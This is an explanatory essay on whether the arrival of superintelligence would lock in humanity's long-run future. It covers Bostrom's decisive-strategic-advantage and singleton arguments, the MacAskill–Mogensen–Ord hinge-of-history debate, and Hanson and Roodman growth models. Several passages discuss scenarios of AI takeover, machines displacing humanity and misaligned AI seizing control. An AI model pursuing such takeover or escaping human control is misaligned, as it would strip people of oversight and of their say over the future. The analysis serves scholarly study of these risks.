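# Would the arrival of superintelligence be a pivotal point for the long-run future?

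## What it means for superintelligence to be a pivotal point

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive work, from mathematics to persuasion to running a company. Nobody has built such a system yet. Some philosophers and AI researchers think its arrival would be a pivotal point, meaning that how it happens would greatly narrow the range of long-run outcomes that remain possible. Others expect advanced AI to change the world a great deal without settling its long-run direction, much as electricity did.

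The dispute matters because the future may be very long. The philosopher William MacAskill (2020) points out in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, which leaves room for about 10,000 trillion more people even at only a billion per century. The answer also affects whether to act now or save and act later. Money that grows at 5% a year after inflation is worth about 17,000 times as much after 200 years. A donor who cares about the distant future therefore has a good reason to wait, unless something happens in the meantime that makes it impossible to change most of what the money could have changed. On some views, superintelligence would be such an event.

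### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar than superintelligence: AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early paper on the subject, used examples to show how high the upper bar is. The chess computer Deep Blue fails to clear it, since it is good at one narrow thing. Corporations and the scientific community fail too. They do things no individual could, but they are too loosely joined to count as a single intellect, and at many tasks they are worse than one person. (Nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community.)

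A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers, whether an AI or a copy of a human brain. It may or may not be conscious. Bostrom argues that once the first digital mind exists, another copy costs almost nothing beyond the hardware to run it.

Two terms from economics also come up often. Capital means productive assets, such as machines, buildings and software, that earn income for their owners. Human capital means the skills, knowledge and health that let a person earn income by working. People cannot sell their human capital outright or copy it, but a company might own a digital mind with the same skills and copy it at will, which would make the distinction between the two kinds of capital less clear.

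As of December 2026, the best public AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and mathematicians and AI companies have used AI to solve some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. These systems still fall short of AGI. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that its strongest public model matched or beat a human professional on 41.3% of a set of real freelance projects.

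### Where the claim comes from

The wider idea that one period of history might decide the rest grew out of worries about survival. Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In *On What Matters* (2011) he called the present the "hinge of history". He wrote that if people used the growing powers they gained from science wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy. In 1994 the astronomer Carl Sagan had described civilisations in general in a similar way. He wrote that species gain the means to destroy themselves through science, and that some set limits and pass safely through the "time of perils" while others perish. MacAskill, who collects these passages, believes that Sagan influenced Parfit, and notes that Parfit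 asserts the claim in his books without arguing for it.

The survival version requires that the danger be high now and low later, and that people be able to reduce it. If the danger stays high forever, humanity probably has no long future to protect. If it will be higher in some later century, that century matters more than this one.

Work on machine intelligence added a different concern, which is control. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Bostrom (2014) developed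 Good's argument at book length in *Superintelligence*, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has also made it central to his work. Both think the first superintelligence could come to decide how all the resources within humanity's reach are used, in this solar system and far beyond it.

This is a larger claim than Parfit's. On the Bostrom-Yudkowsky view, the future could go badly through extinction, but also if civilisation survived, grew enormously, and spent billions of years pursuing goals that nobody alive today would endorse. If the builders instead succeed in giving the machine good goals, those goals would shape everything that follows.

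### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom argues that a single machine, or the people in charge of it, could gain this much power through a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. In his scenario, an AI system becomes about as good as people at designing AI. It helps to build a better successor, which builds a better one still, and capability rises steeply. The project that starts this process first finishes far ahead of everyone else. It can then develop technologies that no rival can match (Bostrom mentions weapons that could safely disarm a nuclear power) and use them to stop anyone from catching up. From then on, the system or its controllers can impose their goals on everyone else.

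The end state is what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can fend off any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a machine that kept the peace and otherwise left people alone. Bostrom suggests that a singleton with good enough surveillance and security technology might be stable forever.

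Whether superintelligence is a pivotal point depends mostly on how far ahead the leading project gets, which depends on how quickly AI goes from human level to superintelligence. Katja Grace (2014) reports in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, that leading technology projects have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If the lead is six months and the transition takes ten years, the runner-up stays close behind, and the two can bargain or fight as near equals. If the transition takes three weeks, the leader finishes before the runner-up has begun. Bostrom thought the final stage might take days.

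Critics have gone after several of the steps. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), which breaks Bostrom's case into numbered propositions, complains that he never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could measure. That is a real gap in an argument about how fast intelligence will rise. The technologist Ramez Naam, whom Magnus Vinding quotes in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, doubts that self-improvement is anything new. The chipmaker Intel uses its own chips to design better chips, a direct feedback loop, and yet its growth has slowed over time. (Intel's loop always had human engineers in it, of course, and Good's argument is about what happens when it no longer needs them.)

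The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest note to Grace's summary, questioned the last step. New technologies normally spread, because their owners gain most by selling them widely and because the rest of the world, being so much larger, soon overtakes a small group that keeps its invention to itself. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. A reader objected that the team need not outproduce the world, since it could steal or aim only to beat the world's armies. Christiano replied that governments would more likely use force to seize the assets of a firm that had grown too strong. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump, especially one that took the world by surprise, could give a decisive advantage. Grace adds that AI systems could together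 be far more capable than humanity and still have no strategic advantage as a group, because different owners might control different copies.

More recent writers apply the idea to states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that a lead of mere months could be decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) says this would require an extremely rapid or discontinuous jump in military power, because with gradual gains other states would run their own projects and keep rough parity. This route to a decisive outcome therefore needs a sudden change for countries as well as companies, which may be why people so often treat "sudden" and "decisive" as one idea.

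### Pivotal, influential and sudden

They are separate ideas, and a further one gets mixed up with them: whether people at the time can knowingly steer what happens.

MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who had a chance to shape the whole future of the human race but had no way of knowing it. That moment was pivotal, but the hunter-gatherer could have brought about a better outcome only by luck. MacAskill uses a separate term, "influentialness", for how much expected good a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at a given time rather than investing it. Influentialness depends on having the opportunity, not on taking it. Somebody who knew in 1910 what Hitler would go on to do, and could have talked him out of politics, was highly influential in this sense even if they kept quiet. Influentialness also varies between people alive at the same moment. A poor farmer in the Central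 African Republic may lack opportunities that a government minister has.

MacAskill uses a small calculation to show why knowledge matters to when a decision is made. Suppose people today have a 60% chance of choosing the right way to use some resource, and a later generation would have an 80% chance. If the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, waiting raises the expected value from 0.6 to 0.8. It would be worth giving up as much as 0.2 to leave the decision to the later generation, provided they could still make it, which they could not if a pivotal event had already settled the matter.

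In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022) objects to the definition because ignorance does not obviously reduce how much good a person can do, only how much they know about it. He suggests asking instead how much good people would have done had they tried, using their beliefs to determine what they would have done and ours to judge its value. This gives the result MacAskill wants for the hunter-gatherer. Mogensen's other objection is harder to address. MacAskill's version of the hinge claim assumes that humanity survives and goes on to fill the stars, so anyone who knew it to be true could stop worrying about extinction this century. Parfit's hinge, however, is a time when survival is in doubt. MacAskill and Parfit are therefore discussing somewhat different hypotheses, and MacAskill's well-known doubts about his own version, which he has since softened,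 do not automatically apply to Parfit's.

Events can be more or less pivotal. In a later Forethought essay, *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill counts an event as pivotal if it could easily have gone otherwise and its effects both last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole future and predictably change how good that future is expected to be. He calls this persistent path dependence. Its strong form is lock-in, a large and lasting reduction in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out. An event can be pivotal even if institutions keep changing afterwards. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world after building superintelligence, the winner's system of government might change many times, and the long-run future could still differ according to which country had won. MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value,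 a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. That would make the century remarkably pivotal, but most of the uncertainty about the future's value would remain.

Writers mean different things by "sudden". Bostrom had days in mind for the last stage. MacAskill, in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, spoke of a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, which is sudden for a parliament or a court. A very fast transition may also be hard for anyone to steer. MacAskill argues that rapid change spoils long-term plans, because planners would have to predict inventions that nobody can predict, and Vinding thinks the chance of improving the outcome may be higher when growth is slow.

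### Four positions

If speed and decisiveness are separate, there are four ways to combine them.

| | Settles much of the long-run future | Leaves the long-run future open |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | One project or state pulls far ahead and takes control | Rapid upheaval, whose effects later events wash out |
| **Gradual** | People lose their influence step by step and cannot regain it | AI spreads over decades, as electricity did |

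Bostrom's account of the first superintelligence is the standard example of a sudden and decisive change.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a gradual change that is just as decisive. People lose influence over economies, states and culture as these rely less and less on human work and judgement, without any system jumping ahead or any AI plotting a takeover. Vinding also thinks that values could lock in during slow growth, perhaps over centuries. Christiano's point about diffusion counts against Bostrom's view, but it doesn't rule out this gradual loss of influence, because widespread AI is part of how it happens.

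Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect a gradual change that decides much less about the long-run future. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan says the transformative effects of AI are decades from completion and predicts that for human labour everything will change yet mostly stay the same. A reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that the effects may arrive slowly at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with what came before. The reply is right that slowness alone cannot show that a change is ordinary, so Narayanan and Kapoor need further reasons for thinking that people will stay in charge throughout.

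The remaining possibility is that superintelligence brings fast change with little lasting effect. AI might compress a century of invention into ten years, ruining some states and enriching others, but later wars, discoveries and changes of belief would alter the outcome until it no longer mattered who had built superintelligence first. The economist Robin Hanson comes fairly close to this view. By Vinding's account, he expects growth to be spread across an economy of machines rather than concentrated in one system. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson also argues that even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so its control would not be permanent. Even if he is right, that power could still rule for about as long as the Earth remains habitable.

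The better support for this position is the historical record, in which almost nothing has stayed the same. MacAskill responds by comparing history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but eventually settles in one slot. The comparison shows that a long period of change can end, but it gives no reason to think this one will. His reasons for thinking so come from particular technologies, such as AI that could enforce a constitution indefinitely.

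People who expect the effects of events to fade over time usually make an exception for human extinction, because it is clearly permanent. MacAskill argues that this exception does not cover an AI takeover. Machines that displaced humanity would probably build their own civilisation, and calling it worse than a human one means predicting the value of both in the very distant future. Someone who thinks such predictions are hopeless has no long-run reason to prefer the human civilisation.

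## How likely is it that any one time is decisive?

MacAskill's doubts about the hinge of history begin with how many people may ever live, a number that will be astronomical if civilisation spreads to the stars. He tests the claim that we are among the most influential of all these people, in his sense of "influential", and takes "among the most influential" to mean something like the top million.

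### The base-rate argument

The argument needs a prior, the probability that a person should give a claim before looking at the evidence for it. MacAskill gets his from the Self-Sampling Assumption, a principle that Bostrom named. In the philosopher Teru Thomas's wording, "A rational agent's priors locate him uniformly at random within each possible world." This means that, for any way the world might be, you should start out treating yourself as equally likely to be any of the people who ever live in it. If m of the n people in that world have some property, your prior for having it is m/n. For example, the prior chance that a given Scot is among the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million.

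MacAskill's figure of 10,000 trillion future people would rise to a trillion trillion if we settled a thousandth of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars, each with as many people as Earth. The prior chance of being among the million most influential people would then be a million divided by a trillion trillion, or one in a million trillion, which is about the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion people are to come, the prior is one in 100 million, roughly the chance of winning a lottery.

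Evidence can raise a prior, and a Bayes factor measures by how much. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this factor gives the new odds. Going from one in 100 million to one in ten means going from odds of 1 to 100 million to odds of 1 to 9, which takes a factor of about 11 million. MacAskill rounds it to 10 million. (A footnote in his chapter defines the Bayes factor as the new odds themselves. That is a slip, and his sums use the ordinary definition.)

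For comparison, a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance gives a factor of about 3, and a common convention treats a factor of 100 as decisive evidence. The arguments that AI will determine the long-run future are informal. They concern events that haven't happened, and when MacAskill wrote, few outsiders had examined them closely. He doesn't see how they could be three million times as strong as the evidence from a well-run trial.

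The comparison with trials is less damaging than it looks, because ordinary observation routinely supplies enormous Bayes factors. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a prior chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, but anyone who sees the cards laid out can be confident of their order. MacAskill uses this example himself, which is why he calls the hinge claim "fishy" as well as improbable.

Suppose the cards come out in perfect order instead, from the two of clubs up to the ace, then the diamonds, and so on. A shuffled pack is as likely to produce that order as any other, but the result would be likely if nobody had shuffled, so there is now a rival explanation. Someone who concludes that they live at the most important moment in history also has to consider a rival explanation, that they have reasoned badly.

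MacAskill gives some reasons to take that explanation seriously. Present events are easier to see than those of the distant past or the future. People who want the world to take extinction more seriously, including MacAskill himself, have a motive to conclude that the danger is large. People in the past have also believed that their own time was decisive. In the third century BC, Li Si, a minister of the Chinese state of Qin, called his time "the one moment in 10,000 ages" when he urged his ruler to crush the rival lords at once.

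In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), the blog post that preceded the chapter, MacAskill used this history to estimate how likely it is that our time is decisive. The founders of the great religions, the leaders of the Reformation and the people who fought the world wars could all have found good evidence that theirs was the decisive time. On the generous assumption that only one of the past hundred centuries would have looked decisive to the people in it, the chance of seeing such evidence at an ordinary time is about 1%, so the Bayes factor is at most 100. That raises the post's prior of 1 in 100,000 to at most about 1 in 1,000.

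This argument is better than the one about trials because it estimates how often people would mistakenly see such signs. But it depends on treating all the signs as the same kind of evidence. Li Si could point to a weak enemy and a strong army, but not to a technology that might hold a set of values in place indefinitely. Judging whether anyone can point to such a technology today requires evidence about AI, which a count of past false alarms doesn't provide.

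### Short futures and long ones

Mogensen accepts the Self-Sampling Assumption but disputes what follows from it. The prior of one in a million trillion rests on the assumption that a trillion trillion people will live, but Parfit's hinge is a time when humanity's survival is in doubt. Someone who agrees with Parfit can believe that the *expected* number of future people is enormous and still think there is a real chance that there will be hardly any.

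It is tempting to handle this uncertainty by working out the expected number of people and dividing by that. Mogensen shows why it's a mistake. Let N be the number of people still to come, counting those now alive, in millions. For any particular value n, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1/n. To get the overall chance, weight each of these by the probability of that value and add them up:

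Pr(among the top million) = Σ (1/n) × Pr(N = n) = E(1/N)

The prior is E(1/N), the expected value (probability-weighted average) of 1/N, which can be very different from 1/E(N). Mogensen's example is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. Suppose the other 90% goes to a future with a trillion trillion people.

| Future | Probability | N (millions of people) | Probability × 1/N |
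|---|---|---|---|
| This generation is the last | 10% | 7,700 | 1 in 77,000 |
| A trillion trillion people to come | 90% | 10¹⁸ | about 1 in 10¹⁸ |

The short future contributes almost all of the sum, so the prior is about 1 in 77,000. The long future contributes almost all of the expected population, E(N), which is 9 × 10¹⁷. Dividing 1 by E(N) would therefore give a prior of about 1 in 10¹⁸, which is too small by a factor of 13 trillion.

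One in 77,000 is still a small number. It would take a Bayes factor of about 8,600 to raise it to one in ten, which is a lot to ask of informal arguments, though nothing like 10 million. The result also changes if one counts generations instead of people. A last generation is automatically the most influential of those that remain, so a 10% chance of being the last gives a prior of at least 10%. (Being the most influential out of one is not much of a distinction, of course.)

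Readers of *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* had already raised a version of this objection, and in March 2020 MacAskill added a correction. He restated the prior as 1/n, conditional on civilisation lasting n centuries, and said the claim worth discussing was the joint one that this is the most influential century and that an enormous future lies ahead. His low figure is right for that claim. But whether an enormous future lies ahead may depend on what people do now. Suppose a generation could have prevented its own extinction and failed to. It had about as much influence as any generation could have, yet MacAskill's condition excludes it from the count because it failed.

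Mogensen also considers whether the argument could be saved by comparing people today only with everyone who has lived so far. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the prior chance of being among the million most influential of them is at most 1 in 100,000. But nobody can send resources to the past, so the relevant comparison for a donor is with people still to come. MacAskill also believes that people today are more influential than anyone before them, so he can hardly argue against his opponents on the grounds that this belief is improbable.

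### Priors that shrink with time

Toby Ord, a philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's survival, raised another objection to the uniform prior in a comment on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. Under a uniform prior, the billionth century is as likely to be decisive as the next one. Ord thinks this is wrong for events that can happen only once. If values lock in or humanity dies out in one century, the same thing can't happen in a later one, so later centuries should get a lower prior probability.

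Ord models this with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose an event has the same unknown chance of happening in every period, and hasn't happened in the first n periods. If every value of that chance between 0 and 1 seemed equally plausible at the start, the probability that it happens in the next period is 1/(n + 2). Ord prefers a variant, the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 and gives a probability of 1/(2n + 2). Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a decisive event in the next century is roughly 1 in 2,000 under Laplace's rule and 1 in 4,000 under the Jeffreys prior.

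Ord then argues for measuring history in lives lived instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the next century counts as about a twentieth of history so far. This raises the prior to about 5%, or 2.5% with the Jeffreys version. Ordinary evidence could then raise the probability above 10%.

MacAskill replied that if the first person who ever lived had used Laplace's rule to ask whether they were the strongest person ever, they would have had to answer 50%, even knowing that billions of people would follow. He also pointed out that the answer depends on whether the count begins with our species, with farming or with the first mammals, and that the probabilities don't add up to one. With three people in all, the rule gives 1/2 for the first, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third, a total of 3/4, although one of them has to be the most influential.

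Ord answered that he would not use the rule for a superlative such as strength if the total population were fixed. He would use it if nobody had any idea how many people there would be, because the first person is then much more likely to be the strongest than the thousandth, who will probably never exist. He would also use it for events that can happen only once, such as extinction and permanent lock-in. For those events, the missing quarter makes sense as the chance that the event never happens. The worry about the starting date is harder to resolve. Ord suggested that people first choose a time frame over which they would give the event a 50% chance, and use the rule only to update from there, which in effect concedes that the rule can't supply the starting point.

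The two priors are for different things. Another commenter illustrated this with the name Steve. The first year in which somebody has the name should fall early in the history of names, but the year with the most Steves could fall anywhere. A lock-in is like the first Steve, and being the most influential person is like being the year with the most Steves. Ord's event seems closer to the question of whether superintelligence might settle the future. In the published chapter, MacAskill called Ord's proposal a red herring because, he argued, any reasons for expecting early people to matter more should be stated openly as arguments rather than built into the prior.

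Ord's more modest point still holds. The base-rate argument works only for someone almost certain that the uniform prior is right. Suppose someone gives a weight of one in ten to Ord's prior of 5% and the rest to the uniform prior. Their combined prior is about 0.5%, and a Bayes factor of 22 is enough to raise it to 10%.

The blogger Scott Alexander extends the point about clocks in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (2024). The writer Freddie deBoer had argued that a lifetime of 100 years, out of perhaps 300,000 years of human existence, is very unlikely to contain anything uniquely important. Alexander agrees for asteroids, which strike at random times, so the chance that the largest strike in human history falls within a given lifetime is about 0.03%. But the chance of a great playwright depends on how many people are alive, and about 7% of everyone who has ever lived is alive now.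 Inventions depend on technical and economic progress. Alexander estimates that 15% to 20% of all such progress, measured by proportional growth in output or productivity, has happened since deBoer was born. He therefore puts the prior chance that the most important invention so far falls within deBoer's lifetime at about 15%. He doubles this to 30% for a change as large as the rise of farming or industry, because there have been two such changes.

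These numbers are rough, and Alexander treats them as such. They are also probabilities of a very big invention, which need not decide the rest of history. Still, his 30% is a thousand times deBoer's 0.03%, mostly because they measure time differently. Anyone choosing how to measure time for this purpose must have some view about what causes decisive events, so the prior can't be as independent of theories about technology as the base-rate argument requires.

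### Whether later people will have more influence

MacAskill's second argument, which doesn't use a prior, is that influence over the long-run future has grown through history, mainly because knowledge has grown. He concludes that influence should keep growing, and that people in later centuries will be able to do more good with the same resources than we can.

MacAskill's main example is a well-educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms and that mice formed spontaneously in piles of straw. This person didn't know how long the future might be, and could have done nothing about an asteroid. They also thought that slavery was natural and that women and foreigners were worth less, so in MacAskill's view their best efforts to improve the future might have made it worse. The case is weaker for people in 1920 or 1970, but he thinks it still holds. Scientists worked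 out the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and the ethics of creating future people became a serious subject only with Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. People today probably have equally large gaps in their understanding. For instance, nobody has a good theory of how to act on tiny probabilities of enormous value, and nobody knows how well civilisation would recover from a great disaster.

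If he is right, a donor should usually invest, both because the money grows and because later people may find better uses for it. If investments return one percentage point more a year than the world economy grows, a fund's share of the world economy is about seven times larger after 200 years. To see the value of better uses, suppose the best option today is worth 1 unit of good, and a future person's best option is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0.5. The expected value of that future option is 1.25, so the donor should pass the money on. If the chance of the better option is only 10%, the expected value falls to 0.65 and the donor should spend now. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the chapter concludes that, in practice, the case for investment remains strong.

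Mogensen finds it odd that later people should have more influence than earlier ones, given that causes come before their effects. People in 1600 helped to bring about whatever people do today. MacAskill can avoid this problem only by counting such effects as the results of investment, which his definition of influence excludes. His answer therefore depends on where direct spending stops and investment starts.

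MacAskill counts saving money as investment, along with using one's time to increase the number of impartial altruists. But he also says that people in 1600 may have had a powerful opportunity to shape the lasting values of their age, and he treats that as direct spending. Winning people over to impartial altruism is therefore investment, while persuading them to abolish judicial torture is apparently direct spending. Mogensen can't find a principle behind the difference. The obvious definition of investment, giving up an immediate benefit for a distant one, doesn't help because MacAskill's argument is aimed at people who think distant benefits matter most. Nearly everything they do would count as investment, so they would have no choice between investing and spending directly.

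Even with a clear line, "more influential" could mean that direct spending does more good now than it did before, or that its *advantage over investing* is greater than before. MacAskill's history supports the first reading, but a donor choosing between spending and investing needs to know whether the second is true. If a pound, whether spent directly or invested, did 1 unit of good in 1600 and does 10 today, direct spending has become ten times better, but there is still no reason to prefer investing.

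This is a strong objection to the advice about saving. It is a weaker objection to the observation behind that advice, because people in 1600 were badly placed to improve the distant future and people in 2400 may well think the same of us. But that observation extrapolates a trend, and a lock-in would end the trend by leaving people in 2400 unable to use their better knowledge to change anything.

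### One planet and fast growth

MacAskill thinks two facts about the present still count strongly in favour of the hinge claim. The first is that everyone lives on one planet, so a single disaster could reach everybody. Civilisation is also tiny compared with what it might become, so a given sum of money is an unusually large fraction of its total wealth. And anyone can talk to almost anyone else instantly. In a galactic civilisation, no person or government could influence the rest of it in a lifetime, because the nearest other star system is four light years away and the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across.

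This fact greatly affects the base-rate argument. If a trillion trillion people will live, the prior chance of being among the first 100 billion was one in ten trillion. Despite those odds, nobody doubts that we live on Earth before the settlement of the stars, because we can see that we do. Alexander compares this to a baby born in Los Angeles who could look out of the maternity ward and see the Hollywood sign. If early people tend to have more influence, knowing that we are this early makes it much less improbable that we are influential. If all of the million most influential people were among the first 100 billion, an early person's chance of being one of them would be 1 in 100,000.

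MacAskill warns against overstating the one-planet argument. The yearly risk of a major asteroid collision is only about one in a hundred million, and most specialists worry more about dangers that a second planet would barely reduce. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, with almost two-thirds of it from misaligned AI. An AI that could kill everyone on one planet could probably reach a second. People may also stay on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, and even a civilisation spread through the inner solar system could exchange messages within hours.

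The second fact is the speed of growth, which MacAskill considers the best argument for the hinge claim. The world economy has recently grown by about 3.5% a year. Hanson pointed out that growth this fast can't last. Even at 2% a year, an economy would grow by a factor of 1.02^10,000, or about 10⁸⁶, in 10,000 years. The galaxy has about 10⁶⁷ atoms, so each atom would have to support about 10¹⁹ times today's world output. The present period of fast growth must therefore be brief compared with a future of millions of years. If certain inventions decide how the future goes, people are more likely to find them while they are inventing quickly.

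Neither fact singles out this century. The calculation about atoms sets an extremely generous limit of one present-day world economy per atom, which 2% growth wouldn't reach for nearly 8,000 years. Growth will presumably slow long before that, but the argument doesn't show when, and it applies to 2300 about as well as to 2026. The same is true of the fact that we live on one planet. MacAskill reasons that someone who gives even a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of fast growth should give at least a 10% chance that it falls within the present 10,000 years or so. Spread evenly, that is 0.1% per century. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* he put his own final credence that this century is the most influential at between 0.1% and 1%, and said the figures felt made-up and unstable.

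A defender of the hinge claim could argue only that people today are among the most influential of the next thousand years. That is enough for a donor, since nobody can reliably pass resources on for a million years. MacAskill agrees that this weaker claim is far more plausible than the original. But its defender still needs a reason to single out this century over the nine that follow, and the arguments from growth and from living on one planet can't provide one.

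He has since found a reason that does apply to the present. In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that spending on AI is going from a tiny fraction of the economy to quite a large one. That can happen only once, because an industry that already makes up most of the economy can't keep growing faster than the economy does. If progress in AI depends on spending, the next five to ten years should bring an unusual amount of progress. He also said that since he first made his sceptical case, people who reason from detailed models of a technology have made better predictions than those who expect broad trends to continue. His examples were the early spread of the coronavirus, the price of solar power and the progress of AI itself.

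The argument from spending is good and much more specific than anything in the chapter. The track record is weaker evidence, because MacAskill admitted that he had kept that record only informally, and that superforecasters, people whose predictions have proved accurate, mostly don't share his new views.

### Whether the time is now, and whether it is decisive

Suppose superintelligence arrives in the year 5000. Someone living then could count the people still to come, as MacAskill does, and conclude that their own time was almost certainly not decisive. But if superintelligence does settle the future, the generation that builds it will live at a decisive time, however improbable that seems to them. The base-rate argument is therefore about whether we will be the generation alive when superintelligence arrives, and it gives no reason to think that its arrival won't be pivotal.

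MacAskill concludes from the base-rate argument that anyone who can't believe we are among the most influential people ever has to reject Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account of how superintelligence will develop. But their account claims both that superintelligence will be decisive and that it will come within decades or a few centuries, and doubting either claim is enough to reject the account. In 2020 it was easy to doubt the date. The more evidence there is that superintelligence is close, the more the base-rate argument has to count against its being decisive, and the more it matters whether MacAskill's prior should be as low as he thought. After Mogensen's correction and Ord's objection, it is hard to defend a prior low enough to outweigh a detailed argument about what the technology could do.

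The argument from growing knowledge also applies only to the present, and even fits well with a decisive event in a later century, which today's donors should save for. Ord assumes that decisive, one-time events are possible and uses his prior to estimate when the first will come. The argument from fast growth also rests on the assumption that some inventions are decisive, and it gives no reason to think that superintelligence is one of them.

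A single event can settle more while humanity lives on one planet. A superintelligence that appeared while everyone lived within a few light-hours of one another could, if it were powerful enough, impose one set of goals on all of them. If people had already settled stars thousands of light years apart, its messages would take thousands of years to reach most of them, and some might have built their own superintelligence by then.

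## What earlier transitions in history show

The argument from fast growth depends on some inventions mattering far more than others. World economic growth has clearly sped up at least twice. It became much faster after people took up farming, and faster again after they built factories. Several researchers have tried to predict from this record whether another such change is coming. Others have studied how quickly new technologies spread, who gained from them and how long the effects lasted, and their work bears more directly on whether a transition can be pivotal.

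### Separate modes of growth

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a curve to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. Nobody measured output for nearly all of that time, but most people lived close to subsistence, so output roughly followed population. The economic historian Brad DeLong had used this to estimate output from population estimates. Hanson replaced the earliest figures with newer ones based partly on genetics.

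He treats history as a series of growth modes, in each of which output doubles at regular intervals. To join an old mode, x, to a new one, y, he uses this formula:

output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

The number a controls how abruptly the new mode takes over. If a is 1, the old and new modes add up. A large value gives a sharp switch, and a value just above zero gives a very gradual one. In the best fit, a is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, perhaps because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. It is 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, where each helped the other grow.

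| Mode | Time for output to double | When it began to dominate | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | over 9.2 so far |

Farming and industry each sped growth up more than a hundredfold. Hanson finds a third speed-up of similar size by adding an earlier mode, the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years. If the next speed-up is like any of these, world output will come to double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. *Economics Of The Singularity*, his later essay in IEEE Spectrum, gives a wider range of a week to a month. He thinks machines with human-level intelligence are the likeliest cause, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries and no improvement confined to one small industry could have so large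 an effect. The industrial economy has already doubled more times than the hunting or farming economies did, so a new mode looks overdue. If the industrial mode lasts for 16 doublings, as many as brain size went through, the next should arrive around 2075.

The range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is less informative than it looks. If every speed-up comes from the same distribution, as Hanson assumes, the next one is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth in size among the four. The chance that it falls between the smallest and largest of the known three is therefore only one in two. One of those three also compares the size of animals' brains with the number of people, which are different kinds of quantity. If it is left out, the chance that the next speed-up falls between the remaining two is one in three.

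World output has grown more slowly since Hanson wrote than his formula implies. The formula puts growth in 2020 at between 5% and 6% a year, which would double output every 12 or 13 years, but output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. Hanson had run a similar test himself by fitting his models to the data up to 1900 and projecting output to 2000. A simpler version, which adds up four growth modes, predicted 35-fold growth, very close to the actual 37-fold. The version he prefers predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the industrial transition 40 years too late.

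### Steady acceleration

David Roodman, who published his model in 2020 while at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, does without separate modes. In his model the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × Yᴮ

Here Y is world output and s is a constant. Growth is steady if B is zero, but if B is positive, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, and output reaches infinity at a definite date. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%.

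He attributes the acceleration to investment in technology. For example, an economy might start with one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produce one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and education doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is now four. The next generation has four times as much to invest, which is enough to triple all four, and output rises ninefold to 36. Technology makes the difference because everyone can use the same idea at once.

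Roodman's figures run from 10,000 BC, when he estimates four million people lived on $400 a year each, to 2019, when world output was about $74 trillion. He adds random shocks to represent plagues, wars and lucky discoveries. Half of his simulations from 2019 reach infinite output by 2047, give or take 16 years.

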